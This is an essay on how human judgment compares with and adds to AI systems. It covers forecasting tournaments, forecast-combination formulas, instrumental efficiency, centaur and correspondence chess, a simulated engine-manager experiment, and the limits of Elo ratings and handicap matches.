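Forecasting world events is a good test for current AI, because the outcomes eventually become known and people and AI can look up the same public news. They compete on about fifty questions in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by 20 August a bot led the summer cup and AI held five of the top ten places. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems finished the summer cup first and second. No AI had won the cup before.

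One tournament win can owe a lot to luck. Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and compared the teams on 99 questions. It combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier, they had been 20 points behind.

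The professionals' lead was even smaller in the summer season, at 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Wilson wrote in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the spring results were close, but that 99 questions were too few to establish a tie.

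Results on ForecastBench, another forecasting test, are similar but more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared leading AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the forecasters worked largely alone. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is reasonable. The Metaculus comparison avoids the problem by using new human forecasts each season.

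### Whether human forecasts still add anything

Even an exact tie between people and AI would not make human forecasts redundant. Let B₁ and B₂ be two forecasters' average squared errors, and let D be the average squared difference between their forecasts. The simple average of their forecasts then has an error of

(B₁ + B₂)/2 − D/4.

If both forecasters have an error of 0.10 and always differ by ten percentage points, averaging their forecasts lowers the error to 0.0975. So when two forecasters tie exactly, their average is better than either one alone unless their forecasts are identical. The gain in this example is only 2.5%, so detecting it might take a very large number of questions.

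Averaging helps in a similar way under the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses. The average of two probabilities never scores worse than the average of their scores, and it scores better if the probabilities differ. The spring teams' forecasts clearly differed, since the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Because the teams' overall scores were so close, averaging the professionals' forecasts with the bots' would probably have improved the bots' score at least slightly.

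Simple averaging fails when one forecaster is much worse than the other. If the second forecaster's error in the example were 0.12 instead of 0.10, the average would have an error of 0.1075, worse than the first forecaster alone. This may explain a result in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which reports a tournament of predictions about new business ventures. The combined predictions of the best human and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than Gemini achieved alone. Larger combinations of people and models also did worse than Gemini alone.

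The solution is to give the weaker forecaster less weight. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value*, work out how much weight is best. Let e be the error of an existing forecast and d the amount by which a second forecast exceeds it. The best adjustment adds λd to the existing forecast, where

λ = −E[de]/E[d²],

and it reduces the average squared error by (E[de])²/E[d²]. Suppose a prediction market gives a 70% chance of an interest-rate cut and a language model gives 55%. If past questions suggest that λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The second forecast has nothing to add through such an adjustment only if E[de] is zero, which is the efficiency condition with the disagreement as the proposed correction.

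Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions that already had forecasts from markets, human crowds or statistical models. They added forecasts from four language models. The best model's error was about 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts after those were corrected for calibration. Combining the language models' forecasts with the existing ones still lowered the error of the existing forecasts by 3.35%. The models tended to make smaller corrections where more people had taken part in the market or crowd.

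In the same figures, combining the existing forecasts with the AI's gave an error about 23% below that of the best language model alone. But the models were fairly weak and could not search for news, so much of that gain may have come from side information. The gain is therefore poor evidence of what people could add to the best bots on Metaculus, many of which do search the news.

Earlier studies also found that human forecasts helped AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which showing language models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%. It also describes a 2025 study in which groups of people and models outperformed groups of only people or only models. The people in the mixed groups were less accurate than the models but more varied.

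Variety matters because AI forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models' predictions on questions from Metaculus's AI tournaments are highly correlated, so adding another similar model helps little. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who makes the same errors. People might therefore still be useful after the best bots have clearly overtaken them, but they would need to make different errors, not just more errors. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer season finished 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

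People can lose this advantage by looking at the AI's forecast first. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the language models the existing forecasts, the potential gain from combining the two sets of forecasts fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. A fair test of what professionals can add to today's best bots would therefore require collecting both sets of forecasts independently, as Metaculus did in the spring. Researchers could then use one season's questions to choose how much weight to give each set, and the next season's to test whether the combination beats the bots alone.

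## Instrumental efficiency and human advice to chess engines

When two forecasters disagree, the outcome shows which was closer. Decisions are harder to compare, because we see only what followed from the option somebody chose. If a company builds a factory in Poland, nobody finds out how a factory in Spain would have done. Chess largely avoids this problem, since researchers can return to a position and play out a different move.

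### Plans an efficient agent will not choose

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you, in a domain, if you can't improve on its choices. Let V(s) be how well a strategy s would serve the agent's goals on average, let a be the strategy the agent chooses, and let T be the set of strategies you can think of. The agent is efficient relative to you if

V(a) ≥ V(s) for every s in T.

Because V is an average, a bad outcome doesn't prove the choice was bad. An agent that turns down an even-money bet with a 10% chance of winning has chosen well, even if the bet would have won.

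Arbital illustrates the idea with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone argues that this AI would carry out plan X, which yields a million paperclips, and you can think of plan Y, which yields two million. If the AI is efficient relative to you, at least one of the following is true:

- The AI will not choose X.
- Y has a flaw that you have missed.
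- X will yield more paperclips than you think.

You can't conclude that the AI will choose Y, because it may have found a plan better than both. The inference rules out one action but doesn't predict which action the AI will take, so it is compatible with Vinge's principle.

Few real agents are fully efficient, and the inference is weaker for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose you are 90% sure that plan Y is better than plan X, but an agent that picks the better of two plans 99% of the time picks X. Before it chose, the probability that X was better and the agent would pick it was 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099. The probability that Y was better and the agent would pick X by mistake was 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. Your probability that X is better should therefore rise from 10% to 0.099/0.108, or about 92%. If the agent were right only 90% of the time, it should rise to 50%.

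This calculation assumes that the agent is as reliable when you think you see a better plan as it is at other times, which may be false. An agent with one obvious blind spot can be right 99% of the time overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where you confidently disagree with it.

### The agent's goals and options

Since V measures success by the agent's own goals, you have to know those goals before you can tell whether a choice is a mistake. An engine whose only goal is to win has no reason to prefer checkmate in three moves to checkmate in ten. A spectator who expects it to finish quickly will wrongly think the slower checkmate is a mistake.

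The comparison should also include only strategies that the agent could carry out within the domain. Bribing the opponent may be a good way to win at chess, but it isn't a better chess move. Arbital also points out that an efficient agent must be able to conceive of any useful strategy that people can. An engine that never considered promoting a pawn to a knight could not be efficient relative to players who consider it, however well it compared the remaining moves.

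An agent can also be inefficient relative to someone who has information it lacks. A driver who knows that a bridge has just closed can choose a better route than a navigation app whose data doesn't yet include the closure. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry guessed that when Google Maps seems to be doing something stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it really is. Such a mistake may show only that the driver has newer information.

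An engine can be instrumentally efficient without being epistemically efficient, and vice versa. If an engine overrates every position by half a pawn, correcting its estimates won't change its moves, because the bias doesn't affect which move has the highest rating. Conversely, an engine might accurately estimate every move it considers but never consider the best one.

### Why a corporation is not efficient

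Large companies can do things that no individual can, but Yudkowsky denies that they are instrumentally efficient. According to Arbital, share prices commonly rise as soon as a company fires its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that many investors had already noticed. If short-term share prices are roughly efficient estimates, the rise is evidence that the company had a better option that outsiders could see.

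Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody knows how to pool people's strategic skill the way prediction markets try to pool their forecasts. If companies were efficient, a well-written contract would be enough to get the best nuclear plant design any human could imagine. Another example from Arbital is a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. It could pick its strongest player but probably could not play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion.

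A group can, however, be far better than any of its members at work they can divide among themselves. Arbital describes Boeing as strongly superhuman at designing passenger aircraft, because its best design is probably far better than any single engineer's. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* therefore allows that corporations are superintelligent in a limited sense. They come closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "collective superintelligence", although he reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups. Such a company may be far better at engineering than any of its employees and still follow a business strategy that any of them could improve on.

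A company's goals are hard to define, which weakens the example. An executive may reject a profitable plan because it carries a risk of personal prosecution. This is a mistake if the goal is profit, but perhaps not if the goal is whatever the executive wants. Yudkowsky answers that companies fail the test under any reasonable definition of their goals. That is plausible, but some of what looks like poor strategy may be people successfully pursuing their own interests.

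### Finding, recognising and overruling

A weaker agent needs up to three abilities to improve on a stronger agent's decisions: finding a better choice by itself, recognising a better choice when shown one, and knowing which of its disagreements with the stronger agent to act on.

Recognising a good choice is often easier than finding it. Many chess players who could not find a forced checkmate in six moves can verify one that a friend has written down. But people can also fail to recognise a good choice, as someone in the eleventh century would if shown a sketch of an air conditioner.

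A human who sometimes finds better moves than a chess engine is of little help unless she also knows when to overrule it. Suppose the engine makes two mistakes in 100 moves. A grandmaster who overruled it whenever she disagreed would correct both mistakes, but she would also replace 18 good moves with worse ones.

If a correct intervention gains G and a wrong one costs L, she should overrule the engine only when her chance of being right is greater than

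L / (G + L).

When the gain and the loss are equal, this threshold is 50%, but she is right in only 10% of her disagreements with the engine. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold rises to 80%.

The condition V(a) ≥ V(s) concerns only the strategies you can find. Taken literally, it is very hard to satisfy, because someone who chose chess moves by rolling dice would occasionally find a better one than the engine's. Arbital's more general definition is more useful here. Under it, an efficient agent never makes a real error "that you can systematically predict in advance". The dice roller can't predict the engine's errors in this way, and neither can the grandmaster if she can't tell her two good corrections from the other 18.

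### The freestyle tournaments

In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults engines during the game. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, distinguish it from the later freestyle format, where a team could combine several engines and several people. Shoresh and Loewenstein report in *Modeling the Centaur* that eight freestyle tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. People and programs could enter alone, or a person and a machine could enter together as a "centaur", with the person making the final decisions. Centaurs consistently finished first, although engines were already stronger than any human.

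Ciancarini and Pareschi give formulas for two effects that are easy to confuse. If P is performance, H the human and A the AI, then

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}.

If a person scores 20% against some opponent, an engine 60% and the two together 50%, the engine has raised the person's score by 30 points, but the person has lowered the engine's by 10. Only synergy, in which the pair outscores both the person and the engine alone, shows that a stronger engine benefits from advice. The freestyle results are evidence of synergy because the centaurs finished ahead of the engines that played alone.

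The people's contribution is less clear. At first, engines were meant to calculate tactics while people supplied long-term plans. But Kasparov, in an account of these events summarised by Ciancarini and Pareschi, emphasised that using several engines well could make up for weaker chess. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch later compared the same players' results in ordinary tournaments and as centaurs. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein, Krakowski and colleagues found no correspondence between the two, and concluded that centaurs needed other skills, such as configuring the machine.

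Many successful centaurs may therefore have been choosing well between engines' suggestions rather than finding better moves themselves. Centaur players said it was important to know what their program was good and bad at. The tournaments also can't isolate the value of human judgment, because a team with several engines had tools that a single program lacked. A better comparison would test whether a person did better than a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, with the same engines and computers.

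### When advice stopped helping

Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) suggested that even the most talented freestyle players were approaching the point where they would add nothing, or do harm. It offered a reason, but noted that the idea needed systematic testing. Older engines had recognisable weaknesses, so a player might know that Deep Blue sometimes misunderstood blocked pawns, or that Fritz, another program, was better in the endgame. As engines approach perfection, it becomes harder to tell which one to trust.

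On this account, the first thing people lost was knowing when to overrule the engine. Ciancarini and Pareschi call the result an "asymmetric error channel", in which a person advising a much stronger engine has few chances to improve its moves but as many chances as ever to spoil them. People may still be useful in other roles, such as choosing and tuning the engines.

Yudkowsky's entries differ on whether engines have become efficient relative to the best players. The Arbital entry with the ladder of ability puts chess engines at "somewhere around this level in 2016", because centaurs were starting to lose to engines playing alone. But the entry on efficiency says that even modern engines are not so good that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever, and that we don't dismiss out of hand a person's claim to have found a better move.

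Both can be true because the entries use different tests. The ladder's test is whether human advice improves the engine's play on average, while the other entry's test is whether a person ever finds a better move. In the example of the grandmaster with 20 disagreements, the engine is efficient by the first test and inefficient by the second.

The answer also depends on the person. The same Arbital entry advises readers to regard a modern engine as efficient relative to them, unless they are grandmasters with hours to think about the game. A grandmaster with that much time may sometimes have good reason to conclude that the engine made a mistake.

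### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. These are the best conditions for a person to find something an engine has missed.

Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, thought that people still added a lot to engines' play when Nastasio interviewed him for *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018). He said that copying an engine's moves could earn a player a fairly decent rating but would not take them to the top. He played out the engine's suggested plans, judged the positions they led to, and then went back and made the engine examine other moves, including some that neither he nor the engine had considered. He listed the possible moves by type of piece to avoid overlooking any. He did not always choose the move the engine rated highest.

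Morrow ranked ninth in the United States while using a computer he had owned since 2008. This is some evidence that computing power was not all that mattered, though a slow computer is less of a handicap when a player has days to run it. He also described a game begun in 2007 in which about 20 people with engines divided up the analysis and beat Gert Jan Timmerman, a former world correspondence champion. In Arbital's example of group play, Kasparov beat "the World", so pooling did not help the group enough to win. Timmerman's opponents may have found pooling easier because they could check each suggestion with an engine instead of arguing about it.

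Edwards (2023) is gloomier in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, although he had just won the 32nd world correspondence championship. Hans Berliner had won the fifth with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards needed only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end without anyone winning a game.

Edwards describes three games in which he thinks he saw further than the engines of the time. In one, an opening book considered only castling, which engines also preferred because it kept an extra pawn, but castling allowed the opponent to block the position and draw. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to a winning endgame. In a 2017 game, he played a bishop move that people and engines had missed because it seemed to lose a piece. He calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month after the game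 ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

The third game, from the world championship final, lasted 119 moves. Edwards wanted to force his opponent to advance a particular pawn, one square at a time, until the defence collapsed. Forcing the first advance took 37 moves. He believed he could force the pawn further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another plan and drew. Edwards thinks that slow manoeuvring of this kind may be people's main remaining hope.

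The first two games are good evidence that people could find better moves than the engines available at the time. The third shows that a person could form a plan too long for an engine's search, but the plan didn't win, and nobody knows whether an engine playing alone would have done worse. Edwards has also become less confident about his past successes, because he analysed his old correspondence games with newer engines and found serious errors in almost all of the games.

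Wins may be scarce because people have nothing left to add to their engines, or because both sides now play so close to perfectly that no advice could produce a win. An agent that plays optimally is efficient relative to everyone, including a superintelligence, so in the second case the failure of human advice would be little evidence of how far people are behind. Correspondence results can't separate these explanations, because almost everyone at the top has an engine. Entering some players who always made the engine's first choice would help.

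### Positions that engines misjudge

Engines still misjudge some fortresses, a well-known weakness that people can recognise. A fortress is a position in which the side with fewer pieces can't win but can't be dislodged either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but no way through, so Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search gets close to the point where the 50-move rule ends the game, and Leela does no better. According to the post, people who have just learned the game can see some of these limitations.

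In such a position, Stockfish is not epistemically efficient relative to the beginner, who knows that the engine's estimate is too high. Its moves may still be impossible to improve, because every sensible move leads to a draw. The misjudgment does harm earlier in the game, when the engine can either enter the fortress or keep its winning chances. Edwards's rook move avoided this kind of mistake, since castling would have let the opponent block the position.

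The best engine can keep a flaw that a novice can predict, partly because the flaw has so little effect on its overall strength. A reader commenting on the post explains that every change to Stockfish must pass a test in which versions of the program play each other, and that detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The reader thinks it would be fairly easy to build a version that handled fortresses correctly but was slightly weaker overall.

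Arbital's advice to ordinary players is therefore slightly too strong. They should trust the engine in nearly every position, but not when it shows a large advantage in a completely blocked position. This exception is useful because it is easy to describe, as are the weaknesses that people have learned to exploit in some Go programs. Most of an engine's mistakes may have no visible feature that players could use to recognize them.

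### A simulated team

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how much a strong engine could gain from a humanlike partner, and how much of that gain anyone could obtain. All the players were programs. The humanlike player was the version of Maia that imitates people rated 1900. Its partner was a Leela network that chose moves without searching ahead, and their opponent was Stockfish.

If Maia and Leela chose the same move, the team played it. If they disagreed, a "manager" decided whose move to play. This setup separates the players' ability to find good moves from the manager's ability to know whose move to trust. Each team played 1,000 games, taking both sides of 500 opening positions, and scored 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

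Shoresh and Loewenstein compared three kinds of manager.

- The expert was a strong version of Stockfish. It evaluated both suggested moves and chose the one it rated higher.
- The trained manager was a network that saw the board but not the suggested moves. Nobody taught it the rules of chess. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed in a training game, the researchers played the game out from each of the two moves, and the network learned from the results whom to trust in that kind of position.
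- The oracle could simulate the opponent. It played out the rest of the game after each suggested move, using the better of the two players for the team's later moves, and chose the move that led to the better result.

In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with the expert, searching one half-move ahead | 0.48 |
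| Team with the expert, best result from deeper searches | 0.50 |
| Team with the trained manager | 0.54 |
| Team with the oracle | 0.80 |

Choosing between the players at random gave a score between Leela's and Maia's, so variety alone did not help. All three managers produced synergy. The trained manager achieved about 36% of the oracle's improvement over Maia alone, and the expert at its best about 25%.

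The expert's result is surprising because, at its greatest search depth, the expert would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of experts to overestimate what others know. Stockfish rates each move as if an equally strong player will make the moves that follow. It may therefore choose a sharp attack that is objectively the better move but wins only with perfect play, and leave it to Maia and Leela, who will go on to make mistakes.

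The trained manager apparently relied more on what it had learned about the players than on evaluating their moves. Its network had learned something about chess, since it gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones. But the researchers found no sign that it was predicting which moves Maia and Leela would suggest.

They also looked for a simple rule for when to trust Maia. They measured 15 features of the game, such as the number of attacking moves available to each side and how freely each king could move. None of them differed much between the positions where the manager chose Maia and those where it chose Leela. A deep network that used only these features still reached a score of 0.47, but a model that added them up with fixed weights always chose the same player. In the early 1980s, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko had found a clearer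 division, with machines better at tactics and people better at judging positions, especially pawn structures. A human adviser could learn that rule, but no one could easily learn the deep network's method.

### Stronger engines and an adviser nobody can use

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks. They strengthened the opponent each time so that Leela alone would still score about 0.5. With the first of these networks, the expert and the trained manager still produced synergy, and the expert now did better. With the two strongest, neither manager improved on Leela alone, though the oracle still did by a considerable margin.

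Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a weaker partner can contribute a lot even when the engine is vastly superior, but that its contribution lies in a few important decisions that are hard to identify. This fits the oracle's sparing use of the weaker player's moves. They caution that the oracle may have chosen those moves sparingly partly because it always uses the stronger player to simulate the rest of the game.

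The oracle's score needs careful interpretation, because no real manager could know exactly how the opponent would reply. The oracle's advantage is similar to that of a predictor in matching pennies who has the evader's complete design. The oracle can choose a move that is bad against most opponents but leads this one into a blunder.

The oracle also gets many attempts. Suppose the programs always respond the same way to the same position. Once the oracle has found a line that wins in simulation, it can follow that line to the end of the game. Every disagreement before then gives it another line to try. If each alternative had only a 5% chance of leading to a win, 20 disagreements would give the oracle a 64% chance of finding at least one win (1 − 0.95²⁰). Maia's suggestions would only need to differ from Leela's, even if they were no better on average and contained no human insight.

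Some of the oracle's gain might therefore remain if a program that suggested random legal moves replaced Maia. That test would show how much of the gain depends on humanlike judgment. The original experiment also used no real people, who can explain their plans and question the engine's as well as suggest moves.

For the two strongest networks, Leela was efficient relative to Maia in the practical sense, because neither realistic manager could use Maia's advice to improve Leela's play. But each trained manager suited only one team and one opponent, and a better manager might make Maia useful again even if both engines played only as well as before.

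## Win probability as a measure of the gap

A contest gives a number, the share of games each side wins, whereas asking whether advice helps an engine gives only a yes-or-no answer. Chess players have long used such numbers to estimate how far apart two players are. *Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) dates the method to the 1950s, when Arpad Elo devised it in the United States. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1971.

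### From odds to ratings

If we ignore draws for now, the odds that one player beats another are the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss, so a player who wins 75% of games has odds of 3 to 1. The Elo system gives each player a rating and assumes that the odds depend only on the difference d between the two ratings, so we can write them as f(d).

Finding f takes one more assumption, which is that odds multiply along a chain of players. If Ana has odds of 3 to 1 against Ben, and Ben has odds of 3 to 1 against Carla, then Ana has odds of 9 to 1 against Carla. Rating differences add along the same chain, so

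f(x + y) = f(x) · f(y).

The only steadily rising functions with this property are exponentials. By convention, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, which gives f(d) = 10^(d/400). The stronger player's chance of winning is then

P = f(d) / (1 + f(d)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Rating difference | Odds | Expected score per game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
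| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |

Because a draw counts as half a point, P is really an expected score. A score of 0.76 could come from 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or from 52 wins and 48 draws. Both results give the same gap under the system, although the weaker player never wins in the second case.

The formula also works in reverse. A player who scores P against an opponent is ahead by

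d = 400 log₁₀(P / (1 − P)).

Elo ratings measure players relative to each other. The predicted result of a game depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 2800 therefore means nothing until we know the other players' ratings.

### Saturation and chains of players

Win probability is least informative about the widest gaps. The chance of winning 100 games out of 100 is about 37% for a player who is 800 points ahead and about 90% for one who is 1,200 points ahead. A 100–0 result fits both leads, so while it is good evidence of a lead of at least 600 points, it sets no upper limit. This is saturation, the point at which a measure no longer registers a wider gap.

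Intermediate players make it possible to measure larger gaps. If seven players are spaced 200 points apart and each neighbouring pair plays 100 games, the typical error in each measured difference is about 40 points. The errors partly cancel, so the 600 games measure the whole gap of 1,200 points with a typical error of about 100. If the strongest and weakest players instead played all 600 games against each other, the weakest would more likely than not win none, and the gap would remain unknown.

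The chain gives the right answer only if odds multiply. In *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) compared two calculations for groups of game-playing programs. One added up the differences between neighbouring programs, and the other used the direct results between the strongest program and the weakest. The two calculations should have agreed but did not, and Cauwet and colleagues conclude that the Elo model describes large gaps poorly.

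If even the best player loses one game in a hundred to accidents such as illness, a dropped connection or a mistyped move, direct results against a weaker player can never show a lead of more than about 800 Elo points, however many players rank between them. Cauwet and colleagues suggest borrowing models from educational testing that set a minimum and maximum win probability.

### Counting the steps in a game

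Chains of players can also be used to compare games. Bill Robertie, a backgammon writer, described the procedure in an article that appears online as The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014). The chain starts with the best player in the world and ends with an absolute beginner, and each player beats the next 75% of the time. The number of steps measures the game's depth.

Robertie estimated 40 steps for Go, 14 for chess, 10 for Scrabble and 8 each for backgammon, checkers and no-limit hold'em poker. Roulette has none. The chess figure follows from ratings, which run from about zero to 2800, with a 75% step being roughly 200 points. He warned that he had real experience only with chess, backgammon and hold'em.

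The famous gap in depth between Go and chess may be an artefact of step size, since the two games look about equally deep when the steps are the same size. Cauwet and colleagues also give Go a depth of about 40, but they define a step as a 60% chance of winning. By the Elo formula, a 60% step is 70 points and a 75% step is 191, or 2.7 times as large. They report a count from European Go ratings that found only 13 levels separated by 75% steps, though it probably missed some levels because it recognised only whole Go grades. Robertie's 14 steps of 75% for chess are equivalent to about 38 steps of 60%.

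Depth also depends on which players exist. Cauwet and colleagues show how to build a long ladder out of very weak Go programs. Each program writes its own number on the board with its first stones, then resigns if its opponent's number is lower. With 20 binary digits, this gives a ladder of about a million programs, each of which beats the next almost every time, though none of them can play Go. By the same standard, "Who was born first?" is a very deep game, because the older player always wins. Counting steps therefore measures a gap in skill only if the players on the ladder are trying to play well.

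Frank Lantz and colleagues (2017) instead tied depth to effort. They consider a game deep if it has a long series of strategies, each somewhat stronger than the last and requiring somewhat more computation. Tic-tac-toe has a short series because a player soon reaches perfect play. *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth* (2019) replies that depth is relative to the player, and proposes testing many different agents on a set of benchmark games to see whether various measures agree. A game can have many steps for one kind of mind and almost none for another, which makes it hard to use these steps as a common unit.

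### Handicaps

A handicap can make the results of a lopsided match informative again. The gap is then measured by the size of the handicap needed to make the match even, rather than by how often the stronger player wins. The handicap can be extra stones for the weaker player in Go, or a missing piece for the stronger player in chess.

A grandmaster with an extra knight used to win or draw most games against an engine. In three matches at knight odds, the engine Komodo Dragon won 3 games against grandmasters, drew 8 and lost 10. Developers then trained a version of the engine Leela for this handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

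The handicaps have grown since. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers fast games against leading grandmasters and slow games against club players and masters, all of which Leela started without a rook. In March 2026, the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won the prize.

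| Leela's handicap | Time for each human player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players rated 1900 to 2463 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
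| Queen for knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong | Lost by 14 points to 20 |

The Elo formula turns these scores into ratings. Leela scored 44.5 points from 59 fast games at rook odds, or 75%, which puts it 195 rating points above its opponents' average of 2714. So without a rook, it played fast chess at a rating of about 2909.

We can learn more about the gap from these results than from an ordinary match, because a grandmaster would lose to a top engine on equal terms. But the results give only a lower limit. Komodo Dragon was already far stronger than any human at normal chess when it lost its knight-odds matches, and the later improvement was largely in playing from behind. Leela keeps the position complicated and waits for mistakes, and a better technique for this might let it give up still more material. All five humans who won slow games at rook odds played with at least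 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, while some players lost with 90% to 92%.

How readily an engine accepts draws also affects its results. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to make the match even, so it often accepts an early draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on. In the slow games, Leela's rating was 2321 against the whole field but 2417 against the titled players.

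A handicap can be converted into rating points, but only roughly. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games against Leela, a player rated about 2600 would break even with an extra knight and one rated about 2400 with an extra rook, which makes the rook worth about 200 points more than the knight. Hikaru Nakamura's results in fast games give a similar difference. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that he lost to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. The formula converts these scores into leads of 338 and 130 points for Leela, a difference of 208. The close agreement is partly luck, because the games were few and Leela's hardware was upgraded between the two matches.

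### Draws, luck and the clock

Optimal play limits how high any ladder can go. Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a losing mistake, and games between the best players increasingly end that way. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. In the correspondence championship that Edwards won, only one of 120 games had a winner, excluding forfeits and the clerical error.

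If a perfect player's opponent makes a losing mistake once in 120 games, the perfect player wins one game and draws 119, for a score of 0.504. That is a lead of three points under the Elo formula. A superintelligence could do no better, so its rating could not show how much more it understood. Organisers of engine tournaments get around this problem by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions, which makes decisive results more common but changes the domain.

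Luck narrows the rating differences between players. If the better player wins 55% of single games, that player leads by 35 rating points. The same player would win 69% of 25-game series and about 84% of 101-game series, and the latter corresponds to a lead of roughly 290 points, even though neither player's skill has changed. To deal with this, Robertie compared contests of equal duration, so he treated a 25-point backgammon match, which takes about as long as a tournament chess game, as a single contest. That choice is reasonable, but another choice would give backgammon a different depth.

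Time limits can affect results as much as the piece handicap does. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's rating was over 100 points higher when players had three minutes for the whole game than when they also got one extra second per move. At rook odds, its rating was almost 600 points higher in fast games than in slow ones. Leela moved at about the same speed in both, so most of that difference presumably comes from people playing better when they have more time to think. However, the two groups of players were different, and many in the slow event were juniors whose official ratings probably lagged behind their strength.

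### Cycles

Elo ratings represent strength on a single scale, which can make their predictions badly wrong. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors. Each player always beats one opponent and always loses to the other. By symmetry all three get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even chance in every match, even though each result is certain.

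There is an exact test for this. If Elo's assumptions hold, then for any three players

odds(A beats B) × odds(B beats C) × odds(C beats A) = 1,

because the three rating differences add up to zero. A product well above or below 1 means that no set of ratings can reproduce the results. If each player is a 2-to-1 favourite over the next, for instance, the product is 8.

Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues proposed in 2020 that many real games have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, widest in the middle, and narrow again near optimal play. If this is right, ratings should be most trustworthy for the strongest players.

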